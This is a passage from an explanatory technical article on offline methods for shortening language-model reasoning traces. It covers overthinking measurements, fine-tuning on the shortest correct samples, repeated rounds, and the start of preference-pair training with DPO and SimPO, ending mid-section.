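# Shortening reasoning traces offline: short correct samples, preference pairs and token pruning

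## Why models reason longer than they need to, and what offline pruning changes

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. OpenAI popularized these models with o1 in 2024, and DeepSeek followed about four months later with DeepSeek-R1 and a training recipe (Raschka, 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*). Long traces help on hard problems, but a model often reaches the right answer early and then keeps writing, redoing the sum another way, checking it and rephrasing it. Researchers call this overthinking.

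Offline pruning is one way to reduce unnecessary reasoning. A practitioner collects traces before training, selects or edits them for brevity, and trains the model on the result. The main alternative is online reinforcement learning, in which the model generates new traces throughout training and longer ones receive lower rewards.

### Tokens, samples and scores

A language model writes text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. Every token takes another run of the network, so longer outputs take more time and money. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's top model in November 2026, costs 40 dollars per million output tokens (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The total bill also depends on how many tokens a model uses. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Zou (2026) compared eight leading reasoning models and found that in 32% of pairings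 the model with the lower list price cost more to use. Much of this was due to trace length, since one model may use 900% more thinking tokens than another on the same query.

Trace length also varies within a single model. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so repeated runs of the same question produce different traces, some right and some wrong. Zou found that one run of a query could use up to 9.7 times as many thinking tokens as another run of the same query. Offline pruning depends on this variation, because it means the model already produces short traces some of the time.

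To sort correct traces from incorrect ones, practitioners mostly use problems with known results. A program compares the final answer with the answer key, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. In the standard recipe that Raschka describes, the trace does not affect this score.

A practitioner can use the checked traces in more than one way. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes example responses and adjusts the model's weights to make each example more probable. For a question $x$ and an example response $y$, it minimizes

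$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. If all the examples are brief, brief responses become likelier.

Online reinforcement learning (RL) works in a loop. The current model writes several responses to a question, the checker scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. The updated model then writes the next batch. To shorten the traces, the practitioner adds a length penalty to the score:

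$$R = C - \lambda T,$$

where $C$ is 1 or 0 for correctness, $T$ is the number of tokens and $\lambda$ is the charge per token. Moonshot AI put a length term of its own design into the reward for its Kimi k1.5 model in 2025.

If $\lambda$ is too large, training favours a short wrong answer over a long correct one. At 0.0001 per token, a correct trace of 1,000 tokens scores 0.9, a correct one of 4,000 scores 0.6, and a wrong one of 200 scores −0.02, so both correct traces rank above the wrong one. At 0.001, the correct 4,000-token trace scores −3, below the wrong 200-token trace at −0.2. To address this, *HMPO* (2026) proposes a reward that multiplies an accuracy term by a length term, so that a wrong answer scores zero however short it is.

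### Thirteen solutions to "2 plus 3"

The best-known demonstration of overthinking is in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a December preprint whose conference version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Chen and colleagues asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" It produced 901 tokens containing 13 separate solutions, where a solution is any stretch of the response that states an answer. The first took 39 tokens and was correct. The later ones counted objects, subtracted to check the addition, converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals, and considered modular arithmetic. On this question, the reasoning models in the comparison used an average of 1,953% more tokens than conventional models, or roughly twenty times as many.

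Chen and colleagues turned the example into two metrics. Outcome efficiency is the share of the tokens that the model had written by the time it first reached the correct answer, averaged over a test set:

$$\xi_O = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \, \frac{F_i}{T_i}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $T_i$ is the full length of response $i$, and $F_i$ is the number of tokens up to the first correct answer. The factor $s_i$ is 1 if any solution in the response is correct; otherwise it is 0 and the response contributes nothing. For "2 plus 3" the value is 39/901, or 4.3%.

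Process efficiency measures variety. A second language model, GPT-4o, groups the solutions in each response by strategy, and only the first solution to use a given strategy counts:

$$\xi_P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{D_i}{T_i},$$

with $D_i$ the number of tokens in those first uses. The 13 solutions fell into seven strategies, which first appeared in solutions 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 12. Their lengths add up to 39 + 109 + 39 + 29 + 29 + 19 + 59 = 323 tokens, and 323/901 is 35.8%. Correctness plays no part in this metric, so a novel but mistaken approach still counts as efficient.

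One question is weak evidence, so the preprint also includes results on standard test sets. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH500 contains high-school competition problems.

| Test set | Model | Accuracy | Solutions per response | Tokens per response | Outcome efficiency | Process efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | QwQ-32B-Preview | 94.8% | 3.1 | 772.8 | 50.7% | 67.6% |
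| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 4.3 | 1,056.3 | 48.9% | 62.0% |
| MATH500 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 93.0% | 3.2 | 2,407.9 | 52.3% | 71.2% |
| MATH500 | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 4.3 | 2,704.3 | 51.0% | 66.2% |

So on ordinary problems, a little under half of the text comes after the first correct answer, which is much less extreme than the 4.3% figure implies. Both models also wrote more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones. On the two easiest levels of MATH500, QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions and DeepSeek-R1 4.6, compared with 3.0 and 3.9 on the two hardest.

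Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a conventional model in the same comparison, scored 92.6% on GSM8K with 220 tokens per response. QwQ scored about two percentage points higher with three and a half times as many tokens. On MATH500, Llama scored 75.4%, while QwQ scored 93.0% with a little over four times as many tokens. These are different models, so length can't explain the whole gap, but a cut that is harmless on GSM8K may still reduce accuracy on MATH500.

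Another reason not to aim for 100% outcome efficiency is that the metric relies on an answer key the model doesn't have while it is writing. In the preprint, the first solution was correct in more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer; in the conference poster by Chen and colleagues, the figure is more than 85%. In the remaining cases, the right answer came in a later attempt, so a model that always stopped after one attempt would have missed it. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the first correct answer more cautiously, as a boundary for analysis, and doesn't assume that every token after it is redundant.

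### Do newer models still do this?

Studies from 2026 find the same pattern in open models released after QwQ-32B-Preview and the original DeepSeek-R1, though the numbers depend heavily on each study's criterion for saying a model "has" the answer.

Some studies look for the point in the trace where the model reaches the answer. *DyCon* (2026) used a language-model judge to locate the first correct answer, which appeared at a median of 33% of the way through the steps for QwQ-32B and 43% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) report that 41–52% of tokens came after the model had reached its final answer, across five models. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* describes a typical case from a ByteDance study, in which the model reached the answer after 500 tokens and then generated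 another 452 tokens of checking and rephrasing.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, cut each reasoning trace at many points and made the model answer immediately, drawing 16 answers at every cut. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after accuracy had first peaked, ranging from 41.1% for GPT-OSS-20B to 74.4% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507. Accuracy at the end of the trace was 9 percentage points below the peak. Some of that drop is probably an artefact, since the highest of many noisy estimates tends to overstate the true peak.

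In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test to correct traces only and got the largest figures of all. Depending on the model and test set, the model still answered correctly after 61% to 93% of the steps were cut from the end. In six of the eight conditions, the median trace needed only its first step. This result reflects the problems as well as the traces, because a model that answers correctly after one step may hardly have needed a trace. When a different model, GPT-4o mini, read the same shortened traces, the removable share fell to between 31% and 60%. The forced-answer figures are therefore a poor guide to how much text a practitioner can safely delete from training data.

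All of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. For the leading models of 2026, the available evidence is about total length. GPT-6 Astra used about a third as many tokens as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on coding tasks, but only about 10% fewer on a broader set of tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with even fewer output tokens. Users also have some control over length through effort settings, of which Raschka counts five or six for each size of GPT-5.6. The trend is clearly towards fewer tokens, but these totals don't separate the tokens before the answer from those after it, so they don't show how much the newest models still overthink.

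### Why training produces the extra text

The usual explanation is that the reward ignores length. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 whether it took 300 tokens or 30,000, another round of checking doesn't lower the reward and might catch a mistake. Zhai and colleagues model reasoning as a series of decisions to continue or stop, and prove that when the reward depends only on the outcome, no finite expected stopping time is optimal. They propose making the reward depend on length too, for example by adding the term $-\lambda T$.

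The theorem describes the best possible policy in their model of reasoning, and real training may produce a different one. The theorem also doesn't fit well with the accuracy losses that Guan and colleagues measured, because if extra reasoning sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one, even a correctness-only reward gives some incentive to stop. Still, it seems right that such a reward does not favour the shorter of two correct traces. Offline pruning supplies that preference through the choice of training data.

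### What makes a method offline

Start with a model and freeze a copy of it, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each training question $x_i$, draw $K$ traces from the reference model and check their answers. This gives a fixed collection

$$\mathcal{D} = \{(x_i, y_{ij}) : y_{ij} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_i),\; j = 1, \dots, K\}.$$

From then on, all training uses $\mathcal{D}$, or a filtered or edited version of it, and adds nothing that the model writes during training. Chen and colleagues built their training data this way, drawing ten samples per question from QwQ-32B-Preview and discarding the incorrect ones. The shortest correct samples averaged 1,051 tokens and the longest 2,259, so the unmodified model could already answer correctly in about half the length of its longest correct samples.

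In online RL, by contrast, the current model generates each batch. Suppose that as its traces get shorter, a model starts skipping a step and making a new kind of mistake. In an online run, the mistake appears in the next batch, scores 0, and becomes less probable. Offline training data doesn't include the mistake, because the reference model never made it, so the practitioner discovers it only by testing the finished model. But offline training is simpler to manage, because the practitioner generates the samples once, can read them before training, and can try several training methods on them.

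Training is offline when its samples come from a fixed collection, whether or not it uses negative examples or a reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for instance, learns from pairs of chosen and rejected responses, and is offline when those pairs are fixed in advance. O1-Pruner uses a reward that scores each stored sample for length and correctness, and is offline because the samples stay the same. A practitioner who draws new samples after every update and fine-tunes only on the correct ones is training online, even without negative examples.

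Offline pruning also differs from stopping a model early while it runs. Min and colleagues built a monitor that ends the trace once the steps become repetitive and the answer is stable, which saved 26.2% of tokens on average without changing the model's weights. Offline pruning needs no monitor because it changes the weights so that the model produces shorter traces.

The first step in offline pruning is choosing the training set. The shortest correct samples are the obvious candidates, and they have the advantage that the model generated them itself. Cutting repeated solutions or unimportant tokens makes a trace even shorter, but may teach the model to write disjointed text. The next choice is the training objective. SFT needs only the good examples, while preference methods also use the long traces that SFT would discard, and a reward-based objective can use every sample, including the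 wrong ones. Checking whether the trained model still reasons as well as the original requires measuring accuracy and length together, on problems hard enough for the missing text to matter.

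## Fine-tuning on the shortest correct samples

The simplest way to use a model's short traces is to train on them and throw the rest away. Moonshot AI did this with eight samples per question for Kimi k1.5, and several later studies use it as a baseline for more elaborate methods. The procedure goes like this:

1. Choose training questions with known answers.
2. Draw $N$ traces from the model for each question, with enough randomness that they differ.
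3. Check every final answer. Discard the wrong traces, and any that hit the token limit before finishing.
4. For each question, keep the shortest trace that remains. If none remains, drop the question.
5. Fine-tune the model on the kept traces with the SFT loss, usually for one or two passes through the data.

If $C_{ij}$ is 1 when trace $j$ for question $i$ is correct, and $T_{ij}$ is its length in tokens, step 4 keeps

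$$y_i^{*} = \arg\min_{y_{ij}\,:\,C_{ij}=1} T_{ij}.$$

Sampling the traces (step 2) takes nearly all of the time. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for a 3-billion-parameter model on a single H100 GPU. Drawing 16 traces for each of the 7,473 training questions in GSM8K took an hour, and fine-tuning took under two and a half minutes.

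### Why selection is per question

Pooling all the correct traces and keeping the shortest fifth favours easy questions, because trace length depends heavily on the question. Suppose the correct traces for an easy question run from 200 to 400 tokens, and those for a hard one from 2,000 to 4,000. Any cut-off between 400 and 2,000 tokens keeps every trace for the easy question, including padded ones, and none for the hard one.

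Munkhbat and colleagues tried both kinds of selection on the same samples. With the global cut, the trained models on average wrote 64% as much as the originals and kept 96% of their accuracy. With selection per question, they wrote 71% as much and kept 99%. Gemma-2-2B did much worse than average under the global cut, keeping only 76% of its accuracy, compared with 91% under per-question selection.

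Selecting the shortest correct trace for each question doesn't help with questions the model never solves. If the model gets a question right with probability $p$, the chance of at least one correct trace among $N$ is $1-(1-p)^N$. For a question with a 5% success rate, that is 19% with 4 samples, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. If only one trace is correct, it is selected by default and may be long. Most of the pressure towards brevity therefore comes from questions the model usually solves. This is partly useful because traces for easy questions have the most padding, but the training set ends up with few examples of hard problems that took sustained reasoning to solve. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) similarly criticizes offline methods in general because good short traces are hard to obtain and training on a fixed set tends to limit exploration on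 difficult problems.

Another hazard is that favouring short correct traces also favours lucky guesses, since guesses are short and the checker tests only the final answer. This matters most for multiple-choice questions. When Munkhbat and colleagues picked short traces to use as example solutions in prompts, they had GPT-4o reject any that merely stated the answer.

### Diminishing returns

More samples give shorter minima, but the gain shrinks quickly. Suppose that, for a given question, the logarithm of a correct trace's length follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.3. About two thirds of the traces then fall between 74% and 135% of the median length $m$. The shortest of $n$ correct traces typically has length

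$$L_n \approx m\, e^{-0.3\, z_n},$$

where $z_n$ is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the mean and the lowest of $n$ normal draws. For 4, 16 and 64 draws, $z_n$ is 1.03, 1.77 and 2.34, which puts the shortest trace at about 73%, 59% and 50% of the median. Going from 4 to 16 samples takes off 14 percentage points. Going from 16 to 64 costs four times as much again and takes off 9. Since $n$ counts only correct samples, a model that is right a quarter of the time needs about 64 draws to get 16 of them.

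The assumed spread is about right for a reasoning model. In Chen and colleagues' data, the longest of ten samples was 2.15 times as long as the shortest, which fits a standard deviation of about 0.25 if nearly all ten were correct.

Munkhbat and colleagues measured how the reduction in length grows with the number of samples $N$ on 64 training questions, averaging over four models. They describe the relationship as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of $N$ shortens the traces by roughly the same number of percentage points. The curve in the worked example flattens faster. The log-linear trend must eventually end because any solution needs some minimum amount of working, but on either curve the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the reduction in length.

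### Five small models on GSM8K and MATH

The main experiments by Munkhbat and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-3B and two models specialized for mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeekMath-7B. None of these is a reasoning model like o1. They write only a few hundred tokens per answer, so most of what training could remove was wordiness. For example, one GSM8K question says that a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and asks for the total. Before training, a related model, Llama-3.1-8B, stated a plan, numbered its steps and repeated the facts of the question. After training, it did the two calculations and gave the answer.

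Adding "be concise" to the prompt worked on some of the models. It cut the length of GSM8K answers by 12% on average, but answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only went from 306 tokens to 304. Training on the shortest correct answer from 16 samples also cut length by 12%, averaged over both test sets, and it worked on the mathematics models too. The reduction on GSM8K still varied widely, from 26% for DeepSeekMath-7B to only 4% for Qwen2.5-3B.

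Munkhbat and colleagues put eight short worked solutions in the prompt, a technique known as few-shot prompting, to get shorter candidates without drawing hundreds of samples. They removed these examples after sampling, so the trained model reasons briefly without them. Samples drawn with human-written examples were shorter, on average, than the best of 256 ordinary samples. Combining examples written by GPT-4o with best-of-16 selection shortened the reasoning most among the self-training methods, by about 30%.

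| Training data | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 78.1% | 242 | 46.4% | 480 |
| Shortest correct of 16 ordinary samples | 77.1% | 214 | 47.6% | 433 |
| Rational Metareasoning | 76.2% | 207 | 47.6% | 433 |
| 1 few-shot sample plus 16 ordinary | 78.1% | 176 | 47.4% | 421 |
| 16 few-shot samples plus 16 ordinary | 75.9% | 153 | 47.4% | 364 |
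| Solutions written by GPT-4o | 76.4% | 156 | 40.4% | 400 |
| Solutions written by people | 65.7% | 128 | 33.9% | 244 |

The table averages over the five models, and its few-shot rows use the GPT-4o examples. The 12% and 30% figures are averages of each model's percentage change, so they don't quite match the percentages calculated from the token columns.

The 30% saving is the average of a 36% cut on GSM8K and a 24% cut on MATH, and it took 32 samples per question instead of 16. With 8 samples of each kind, the saving was 26%. Average accuracy stayed about the same only because a gain on MATH offset a loss on GSM8K, where Gemma-2-2B dropped from 65.4% to 59.3%.

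The 16 ordinary samples help keep hard questions in the training set. A model that imitates short examples may be too terse to solve a problem that needs a long solution, and a problem with no correct trace is dropped. Munkhbat and colleagues therefore pooled both kinds of sample and took the shortest correct trace for each question. On a hard question, this may be an ordinary trace because no few-shot sample was correct. When they drew only one few-shot sample per question, 18% of the questions in the final set were there only because of ordinary samples, with traces at 113% of normal length. Overall trace length did not increase, because ordinary samples also replaced longer few-shot traces on other questions. Including ordinary samples most clearly helped Llama-3.2-3B with human-written examples in the prompt. It scored 31.8% on MATH without them and 42.0% with them, compared with 44.4%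 before training. Elsewhere the difference was mostly small, and with a single GPT-4o-prompted sample, average MATH accuracy was slightly higher without them.

Training directly on solutions written by humans or GPT-4o did much more damage. Human solutions lowered accuracy by more than 12 points on each test set, and GPT-4o's lowered it by 6 points on MATH. Brevity can't explain the GPT-4o result, because models trained on its solutions wrote 400 tokens per MATH problem, compared with 364 for models trained on their own shortest samples, and still scored 7 points lower. Much of the loss came from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the strongest of the five models on MATH, which fell from 69.8% to 49.2%, while Gemma-2-2B, the weakest, improved by 2 points. A likely reason is that training on a model's own traces changes little except length, whereas training on another author's solutions also replaces methods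 that were working.

The self-trained models shortened their reasoning by between 20% and 40% on the two lowest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, and by less as the problems got harder, even though they were given no difficulty labels. This is consistent with how the samples were selected, since easy questions have more correct samples to choose from and more unnecessary text to remove.

Munkhbat and colleagues used Rational Metareasoning, which De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths proposed in 2024, as their main training baseline. It scores samples with a reward that balances correctness against length, and it alternates between sampling and training. They gave it 4 samples per question in each of 4 rounds, to match the budget of 16 samples per question. Its results were almost the same as those of plain selection, so the more elaborate score helped very little here.

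### Why SFT often shortens reasoning models so little

In Munkhbat and colleagues' experiments, shorter training data reliably produced shorter answers, but the effect is often much weaker in reasoning models. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned QwQ-32B-Preview on the shortest correct response out of ten samples for each training question. These responses averaged 1,051 tokens, 27% fewer than the 1,435 the model produced with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. After fine-tuning, the average response on MATH500 fell by only 2%, from 2,408 tokens to 2,360. Accuracy was essentially unchanged, at 93.2% compared with 93.0% before.

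The training examples are part of the explanation. The shortest samples still contained 2.5 solutions each, compared with 3.1 for greedy decoding, and about 30% of their text came after the first correct answer, so the model was still trained on examples of rechecking. After training, it wrote 3.0 solutions per response instead of 3.2. Cutting each trace at its first correct answer would remove the rechecking, but this has its own risks. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) objects more broadly to using length as the criterion, because length doesn't show which segments of a trace contribute to the result.

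The test questions were also harder than the training questions, judging by response length, since greedy decoding averaged 2,408 tokens on MATH500 and 1,435 on the training set. A few very long responses can dominate an average token count, but outcome efficiency weights every question equally. After SFT, outcome efficiency rose from 52% to 60% while the token count barely changed, as one would expect if SFT shortened responses to easy questions but not the long traces.

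An experiment by another group fits that reading. *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on questions that the model had answered correctly in all 16 attempts. SFT cut its responses from 1,677 tokens to 805 on GSM8K, but only from 4,223 to 3,844 on MATH500. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 2.4 points.

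A third consideration is how weak the training signal is. When a model trains on its own samples without any selection, the expected update at the start is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = 0.$$

All the systematic pressure towards brevity has to come from the selection. Always picking the shortest of $n$ correct samples gives a new distribution over traces, whose distance from the original (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

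$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

ignoring ties in length. For ten samples this comes to 1.4 nats, a nat being the natural-logarithm version of a bit. Over a trace of 1,051 tokens, that is about 0.0013 nats per token, and the rest of what SFT fits is the wording of the particular examples. For the shortest of 16 samples at 200 tokens each, the figure is about 0.009, seven times as much, which may help explain why the small models responded better. The argument is rough. The signal isn't spread evenly over the tokens, and with enough data and training, SFT should in principle reproduce the length of the shortest samples.

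SFT also provides no signal against long traces, because its loss covers only the traces that the practitioner keeps. A long trace becomes less likely only because probabilities must sum to one, and the same is true of a short trace outside the training set. Results from Chen and colleagues give this explanation some support. When they trained with DPO, using the same short samples as the chosen responses and the longest ones as the rejected responses, length on MATH500 fell by 20%.

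The comparison by Hong and colleagues gave more mixed results. On MATH500, DPO shortened traces by 33% and SFT by 10%. On GSM8K, SFT shortened them more, by 52% against 37%, but it lost 2.4 points of accuracy while DPO gained one. SimPO, another preference method that trains against the rejected trace, shortened traces by only 11% on MATH500. The methods are hard to compare because Hong and colleagues evaluated them all after 50 training steps, but used a learning rate for SFT that was twice the one for DPO and twenty times the one for SimPO. The lack of a penalty on rejected traces in SFT probably matters, but it can't explain all of SFT's weakness on hard problems, or its large effect on easy ones.

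### Short traces from another model

If the main obstacle were an old habit of writing long traces, SFT should work better on a model without that habit. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two conventional models, which lack it, in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*. They used s1, a set of 1,000 questions for teaching a conventional model to reason, and had QwQ-32B write ten responses to each question. They made three versions of the dataset, with the shortest response to each question in S1-short, the longest in S1-long and a random one in S1-random. They then fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on each version.

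The traces came from a different model than the ones being trained. Hassid and colleagues also describe choosing traces by length alone, without checking correctness, so this isn't quite fine-tuning on the shortest correct samples.

| Model | Training set | Competition accuracy | Competition tokens | GPQA-Diamond accuracy | GPQA-Diamond tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | S1-random | 56.3% | 17,729 | 62.5% | 11,566 |
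| 32B | S1-long | 56.0% | 18,094 | 63.7% | 12,279 |
| 32B | S1-short | 57.9% | 16,706 | 64.8% | 10,845 |
| 7B | S1-random | 18.2% | 24,686 | 39.1% | 14,095 |
| 7B | S1-long | 16.8% | 25,586 | 38.5% | 15,528 |
| 7B | S1-short | 18.0% | 23,256 | 40.3% | 13,093 |

The competition columns average scores on three sets of 30 mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions. Hassid and colleagues conclude that training on shorter traces gives better models, but the evidence for better accuracy is weak. A gain of 1.6 points over 90 problems means about one and a half more problems solved, and the 7B model gained nothing on the competition sets. Differences in the correctness of the training traces may also explain some of the gain. In a separate test by the same group, with 20 samples per competition problem, QwQ-32B's shortest trace was right 71% of the time and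 its longest 57%. If the s1 questions behave similarly, S1-short contained more correct solutions than S1-long.

The effect on length is more consistent but small. Both models wrote 5.8% fewer tokens on the competition problems after training on S1-short than after training on S1-random. Training the 32B model on the shortest traces instead of the longest reduced its token count by only 8%. The difficulty of the problems seems a more likely reason for the small effect than the lack of a penalty on old long traces, because a model that hasn't found the answer keeps reasoning, whatever the length of its training examples. The missing penalty can hardly explain it, since neither model had much of a habit of long reasoning before fine-tuning.

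*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer model, Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on the shortest correct of eight samples, using a pool of 13,000 mathematics problems. Across seven test sets, average length fell 9%, from 8,295 tokens to 7,536, and accuracy went from 69.9% to 69.7%. The researchers also tried a cruder edit, deleting the summary that the model writes between its reasoning trace and its final answer. Training on the result worked slightly better, with an average length of 7,475 tokens and 70.1% accuracy.

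### Repeated rounds

A practitioner can also sample again from the shortened model and repeat the process. In the worked example above, the shortest of 4 samples has 73% of the median length. If the model learned the whole reduction and the spread of lengths stayed the same, a second round of 4 would bring the length down to 54% of the original median. A single round would need about 30 correct samples to reach that length. Real training achieves less of the reduction, but repeated rounds are attractive because they need fewer samples. Each round is offline, though a long series of short rounds is effectively online training.

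Munkhbat and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which repeated best-of-$N$ selection gave higher accuracy and shorter reasoning than a single round. The most thorough test so far is *Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026), which ran two rounds on Qwen3.5-9B. Each round drew four samples for each of 3,000 new questions and kept the two shortest correct samples per question. Another 9% of the training examples were correct answers that the model worked out after reading its own four attempts. A round of training took about an hour on one GPU.

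On 8,983 held-out problems, with a limit of 32,000 thinking tokens, the trained model used 34% fewer tokens than the original, and accuracy went from 82.2% to 82.0%. The confidence interval rules out a loss of more than one percentage point. To find out what thinking had been removed, Lorup interrupted traces every 2,048 tokens and forced an answer. About 86% of the saved thinking came after the answer had stopped changing.

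Lorup got a 34% saving from four samples per question, while Chen and colleagues got 2% from ten. The second round helps explain the difference, as does the amount Qwen3.5-9B had to cut, since 54% to 64% of its thinking came after the answer had settled. The token limit during sampling probably also contributed much of the saving, though Lorup did not test this. Samples had to finish within 8,000 tokens, while the original model averaged 16,000 per trace on Lorup's development problems. The kept examples averaged about 3,500 tokens in the first round. A fixed limit acts partly as a global cut because it keeps any problem that needs more than 8,000 tokens out of the training set, however the selection treats each question.

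As one would expect, the trained model did worse on hard problems. When Lorup let unfinished traces run to 80,000 tokens, the trained model solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 problems in the hardest test set than the original did (confidence interval 1 to 49). Fifteen of the 25 were among the 279 competition problems. The 32,000-token limit hid this loss because it cut off the original model more often than the trained one.

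The same recipe saved 43% on the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, but only 1% to 4% on Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model from a different developer. Lorup's explanation is that Olmo's traces were already short, at 9,800 tokens per trace, and that selection can shorten them only as far as their length varies between samples. Lorup also sampled Olmo at a lower temperature than the Qwen models, following each developer's recommendation, which may have made its traces more alike.

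Rewriting can avoid that limit. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), the current model answers a question, then rewrites its response without seeing the reference answer, following a prompt that asks for a direct solution. The rewrite becomes a training example only if it is shorter than the original, ends naturally, has a valid structure and reaches the correct answer. The method is online because the model generates new responses and rewrites in every training round, but the same filter would work on a fixed collection of traces.

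## Training on pairs of short and long correct traces

Unlike SFT, preference training also trains the model against long traces. The practitioner pairs a short trace with a long one for the same question, marks the short one as chosen and the long one as rejected, and trains the model to make the chosen trace more likely relative to the rejected one.

Researchers first built these methods for chatbots, where a person or another model decides which of two replies is better. Here, the label comes from a rule that prefers the shorter of two correct traces. These labels are easy to produce, but they don't show which steps made the other trace longer.

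### From a preference to a loss

Call the chosen trace $y_w$ (the winner) and the rejected one $y_l$ (the loser), with lengths of $T_w$ and $T_l$ tokens. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for predicting a contest from the strengths of the two sides. If each trace has a score $r$, then

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

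Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

In the older approach, engineers train a separate reward model to supply $r$. They then use RL to maximize the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, which keeps the trained model from drifting too far. This problem has a known solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

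where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both traces, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ leaves a margin that is easy to compute. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a trace:

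$$\Delta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The margin and the loss are then

$$M_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\big[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big], \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(M_{\text{DPO}}).$$

DPO therefore needs no reward model and no new samples. At the start, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen trace becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

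Because only the difference matters, the loss can also fall while the chosen trace becomes less likely, provided that the rejected trace loses more. Reasoning preference optimization (RPO) addresses this by adding the SFT loss on the chosen response, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$L_{\text{RPO}} = L_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

### What length does to DPO

The log-probability of a trace is a sum over its tokens, so small changes per token add up to more in a long trace. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of every token in both traces by $d$ relative to the reference model. The chosen trace loses $dT_w$, the rejected one loses $dT_l$, and the margin becomes

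$$M_{\text{DPO}} = \beta(-dT_w) - \beta(-dT_l) = \beta d\,(T_l - T_w).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, $d = 0.01$ and traces of 600 and 1,800 tokens, the margin rises by 1.2 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.26. Each token is only about 1% less probable than before, and the model has not learned which steps to drop. The chosen trace is now about 400 times less likely, because its log-probability has fallen by 6. That probability moves to other text, which the loss does not require to be short or even sensible.

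A useful change can raise the margin by the same amount. Suppose 12 tokens in the long trace each start an unnecessary check, for example with the word "Wait". Lowering the log-probability of each of those tokens by 1 and leaving everything else unchanged raises the margin by 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, so the DPO loss is the same in both cases.

### Dividing by length

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced the DPO score with the average log-probability per token, which removes the reference model:

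$$M_{\text{SimPO}} = \frac{\beta}{T_w}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{T_l}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma, \qquad L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma(M_{\text{SimPO}}).$$

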